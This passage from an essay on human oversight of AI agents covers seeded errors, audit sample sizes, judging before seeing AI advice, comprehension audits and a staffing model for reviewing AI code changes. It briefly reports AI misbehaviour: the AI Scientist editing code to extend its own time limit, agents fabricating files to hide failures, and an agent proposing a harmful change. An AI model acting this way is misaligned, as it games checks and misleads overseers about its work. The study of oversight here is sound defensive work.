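Mitchell and colleagues list some signs of fading attention that are easier to track. Reviewers may approve items faster, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, such as an improvement in the agent. Seeded errors are better evidence because the team knows the right answer. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear this may learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones, so it is safer to use the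 results to guide workloads than to rank employees.

### Auditing a random sample

Seeded errors measure how well people review the items they see. For items that nobody reviewed, an organisation can examine a random sample afterwards. The number it needs comes from a short calculation:

1. If a share p of items contain an error, the chance that n random items contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. When p is small, this is close to exp(−pn).
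3. That chance is 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so n is about 3/p.

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 items can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, the auditor would have had at most a 1 in 20 chance of finding nothing. If the auditor finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only a share d of errors will find them in a share pd of items, and so needs to check about 3/(pd) items. If d is 60 per cent, supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes 500 items. At 20 minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work.

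The number of items to audit rises quickly as the target error rate falls. The same auditor would need 5,000 items to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, and 500,000 for a rate below 1 in 100,000. Audits can therefore show that common errors are under control, but they can't rule out rare catastrophes. They also find errors only after release. The sample must be random, because auditors who choose suspicious items will find more errors but can't work out the overall rate from them.

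An audit can also test whether seeded errors are realistic. Suppose the team in the previous example released 10,000 items that month, including the 30 errors it believes reviewers missed. A thorough audit of 1,000 of those items should find about three errors. If it finds ten, the seeded errors were probably too easy to catch.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer keeps it from anchoring their initial judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea and two others on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

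Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table groups these three designs as "delayed help".

| | No AI | Immediate help | Delayed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
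| Got the whole answer right, over all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Delaying the help made participants less likely to follow the AI's wrong choice of ingredient, though they still did much worse on those questions than people without an AI. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole answer, including the substitute, people followed wrong suggestions 30 per cent of the time with immediate help and 26 per cent with delayed help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall performance did not improve either. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not favour judging first over the other two. In the 2026 heart-sound trial, judging first did not help doctors.

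Judging first also takes time, and for a long report or program it can mean doing the job twice. Participants in the meal experiment rated the delayed designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs.

A first judgement may be more useful if the organisation keeps it separate from the machine's answer and combines the two by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports this approach over showing people the AI's advice. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the program (right about 90) and the doctor (right about 80) agree on 74 and are both right about 72. Suppose a second doctor, who has seen neither answer, settles the other 26 cases and is also right 80 per cent of the time. About 93 patients then get the right diagnosis, compared with 90 when the program works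 alone. However, the second doctor must be right in more than 18 of the 26 cases to improve on the program, which may not happen if both doctors find the same cases hard. The hospital also pays for a second opinion on about a quarter of its patients.

Recorded first judgements can also reveal a failing machine. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice a malfunction than a doctor under time pressure. Suppose doctors are right 80 per cent of the time, an AI's accuracy falls from 96 to 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. The doctors and the AI will then disagree in 44 per cent of cases instead of 22 per cent. A doctor who sees ten cases may not notice two extra disagreements. A hospital that collects 1,000 cases would see about 440 disagreements instead of 224, far more than chance could explain.

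### Regular work without the machine

Reviewers can keep their skills by doing some of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions. Schlicker and colleagues think judging each case first might also help preserve skill, though it takes more time.

The evidence that AI use can harm skill is stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on software developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, without saving a significant amount of time on average. But they were learning a new skill rather than maintaining one, so the experiments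 can't show how much practice an experienced reviewer needs.

Half a day of unaided work a week takes up 10 per cent of a full-time job. An organisation can offset some of that time by using the practice as an audit. The reviewer completes a randomly chosen item from scratch and compares the result with the machine's version. A difference may expose an error that the reviewer would have accepted when reading the machine's version.

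### Evidence from outside the machine's own account

A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary can check whether it sounds sensible, but not whether it is true. Passi and Singh (2026) studied scientists who test AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

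The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, runs its own experiments. When some experiments exceeded a time limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished results might never have known, but a separate record of which files had changed would have exposed the edit.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. They cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or replacing sources they could not open. They also cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A plan can help a reviewer understand the work, but it is weak evidence of what the agent did.

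An agent can produce raw logs faster than anyone can read them. Passi and Singh recommend showing people selected cues that suit the task. The most useful cue is a fact that would contradict the machine's output if it were seriously wrong. The nurse at UCSF could have been shown the normal dose range for the antibiotic, and a Robodebt officer could have been shown a fortnightly payslip. Someone must choose these facts in advance and collect them from another source, which takes time and may require access to other organisations' records.

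### Making failures obvious and limiting their harm

People do not need much vigilance to notice a machine that has stopped. A program that can't find a claimant's payslips can stop and leave the field blank instead of filling it with an average. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing agents with impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether they report that they can't complete them.

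Organisations can test an automatic checker in a similar way by sending it a known error every hour. If the checker misses the error, the system alerts someone that the checker is broken. This is one answer to Bainbridge's question about who would notice when the alarms stopped working, though somebody must still act on the alert. Systems that report their failures also interrupt people more often, so an organisation may be tempted to have the systems guess instead.

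A delay before automated decisions take effect can give people time to notice a fault before it does harm. A benefit office that waits a day before sending out demands for repayment can use that day to find a faulty rule and cancel the demands it produced. A software company can release a change to 1 per cent of its users first, so that an error harms few people in the first hour. Delays also hold up correct decisions, and they are useless if nobody looks for faults in the meantime.

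People can correct errors they find later if the action is reversible. A company can restore an earlier version of a program in minutes, but it can't make a leaked password secret again. Human review is therefore most valuable before actions that nobody can undo. Even a reversible decision can do lasting harm, as Robodebt did before the government cancelled the debts.

Faults that spread within seconds need an automatic stop, which Knight Capital's router lacked. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs a company £10,000 and an unchecked fault costs £10 million. Stopping at every alarm then saves money if more than 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. The company should tolerate many false alarms, provided that the system has a safe state to stop in and staff don't switch the alarm off. The case for automatic stops rests mainly on accidents and this sort of arithmetic, and a device that intervenes by itself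 can also cause an accident, as the propeller aircraft at Los Angeles showed.

### Proposals for supervising AI agents

AI agents make several of these problems worse. Users often have to pursue their own goals while approving the agent's requests and judging whether each step is safe. They can then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue." Like Bainbridge, they argue that supervision weakens the skills it requires.

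They also describe how this decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever looks fluent, and developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then find errors even harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a working system.

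Besides planted errors and unaided practice, they propose that the agent question the reviewer at important moments, for example by asking what assumption an approval rests on. They would group related actions so that the reviewer can judge them together, and let software check anything that needs no judgement. Employers would enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve. Reviewers would not give approvals that benefit them.

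Their paper is a position paper and includes no trial of these measures, alone or together. Asking reviewers to judge first has had mixed results, and airports already use planted errors. Other proposals are new, such as tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. The measures also compete for reviewers' time. Reviewers could start clicking through a question that appears before every approval, so an organisation would have to reserve such questions for a few decisions.

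Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as they happen. The workloads do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to manage the new one. Their case for breaks, shifts and planted errors is stronger, because these measures don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

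Passi and Singh put more of the responsibility on organisations. They want the companies that build agents to make it easy to trace a result to the steps that produced it. They want the organisations that use agents to give overseers time, training and authority, and to secure the right to inspect records after a failure. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they have not tested their recommendations in a trial.

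Human review of an agent's work can succeed. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project. The human reviewer recognised the danger and rejected the change, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

### Asking people to explain the work

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits" for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. An independent auditor selects a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible must then explain it in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, much like an oral examination. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions.

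The auditors ask how the work is designed, what choices the team made and how the work could fail. At least one person must be able to answer these questions about each important part. Nobody has to explain model behavior beyond what the field currently understands. The company gets short notice so that people can't learn the material just for the meeting. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Individuals face no disciplinary action.

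The reasoning behind the 3/p rule also gives the number of audits needed. If teams would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only 5 per cent, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the first case would require 35 audits instead of 17.

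No company has yet piloted the idea, but Bodkin and colleagues present evidence that human attention is under strain. They analysed public software projects from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Yet people still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without signs of AI use, so a high review rate can hide a decline in how much reviewers write.

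Developers may leave fewer comments because they discuss the code elsewhere or because it needs fewer corrections, so a drop in comments does not prove that they understand less. The main advantage of a comprehension audit is that it would test understanding directly. But a team that understands its design can still overlook a faulty line, so the company would also need to check the work. The auditors would also need to be as expert as the developers. If four people attend each meeting, 17 audits of 90 minutes take about 100 hours of staff time, not counting preparation.

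### A team with 1,000 code changes a day

Suppose AI agents send a software team 1,000 code changes a day, and 20 of these contain a serious error that the automated tests miss. A careful review takes 30 minutes and catches 75 per cent of serious errors. Each reviewer spends four hours a day on review, enough for eight changes, and the rest of the day writing code without AI. On an average day, one reviewer in ten is away. These figures are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure its own.

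Reviewing everything would take 500 hours a day. The team would need 125 reviewers at work each day, so it would have to employ 139. A smaller team could divide its time as follows.

| Work | Changes a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every high-risk change | 50 | 25 |
| Review other changes that automated checks flag | 50 | 25 |
| Audit a random sample of the remaining 900 | 20 | 10 |
| Review seeded errors | 5 | 2.5 |
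| Total | 125 | 62.5 |

This takes 62.5/4 = 15.6 reviewers at work. Allowing for absences, the team must employ 18.

High-risk changes are those that affect payments, access permissions or stored data, and any change to the tests, logs and limits that control the agents. The team should sort changes by the files they touch, not by the agent's risk rating. In each review, the reviewer reads the original request and notes what the change should do and how it might fail before opening the agent's summary. The reviewer then reads the summary next to the changed lines and a log that the agent can't edit.

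Suppose 4 of the 20 serious errors are in high-risk changes, 8 are in flagged changes and 8 are in the remaining 900. Reviewers catch 9 of the 12 in the first two groups, so 11 get through. That is a poor result, but spreading the same 62.5 hours over all 1,000 changes would leave less than four minutes for each, and reviewers would catch only about three to five of the 20 errors on the earlier capacity model. Sorting also raises the share of reviewed changes that contain errors from 2 to 12 per cent, which cuts the miss rate from 42 to 20 per cent in the model with d′ = 3.

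About one high-risk error a day still gets past a single reviewer. If a second person reviews each high-risk change without seeing the first review, and the two reviewers miss errors independently, this falls to one every four days. The second review takes another 25 hours a day and raises the number of employees from 18 to 25. For the other ten errors, the team has to limit the harm. It can release each change to 1 per cent of users first and have software restore the old version if failures rise. This won't catch an error that causes no visible failure.

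The audit covers 400 changes in a month of 20 working days. With 8 errors in every 900 unreviewed changes, auditors who catch 75 per cent should find two or three a month. Even if they found none, they could claim only that the error rate was below 3/(400 × 0.75) = 1 per cent, which allows up to nine errors a day. To support a claim each month that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, they would have to audit 200 changes a day, which would require 25 more reviewers.

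The team also needs a rule for busy days. If more than 100 changes are waiting for review, the agents stop producing more changes of those kinds until the reviewers catch up. If high-risk changes rise permanently from 50 to 70 a day, the team must hire three more reviewers or keep the agents waiting.

Seeded errors show whether the workload is realistic. The team plants 100 a month, so if reviewers catch 75, the true catch rate is probably between about 66 and 82 per cent. The team can also compare how many seeded errors reviewers catch early and late in the day. If they catch clearly fewer in their fourth hour, the team should limit them to three hours of review a day, which would require 24 reviewers instead of 18.
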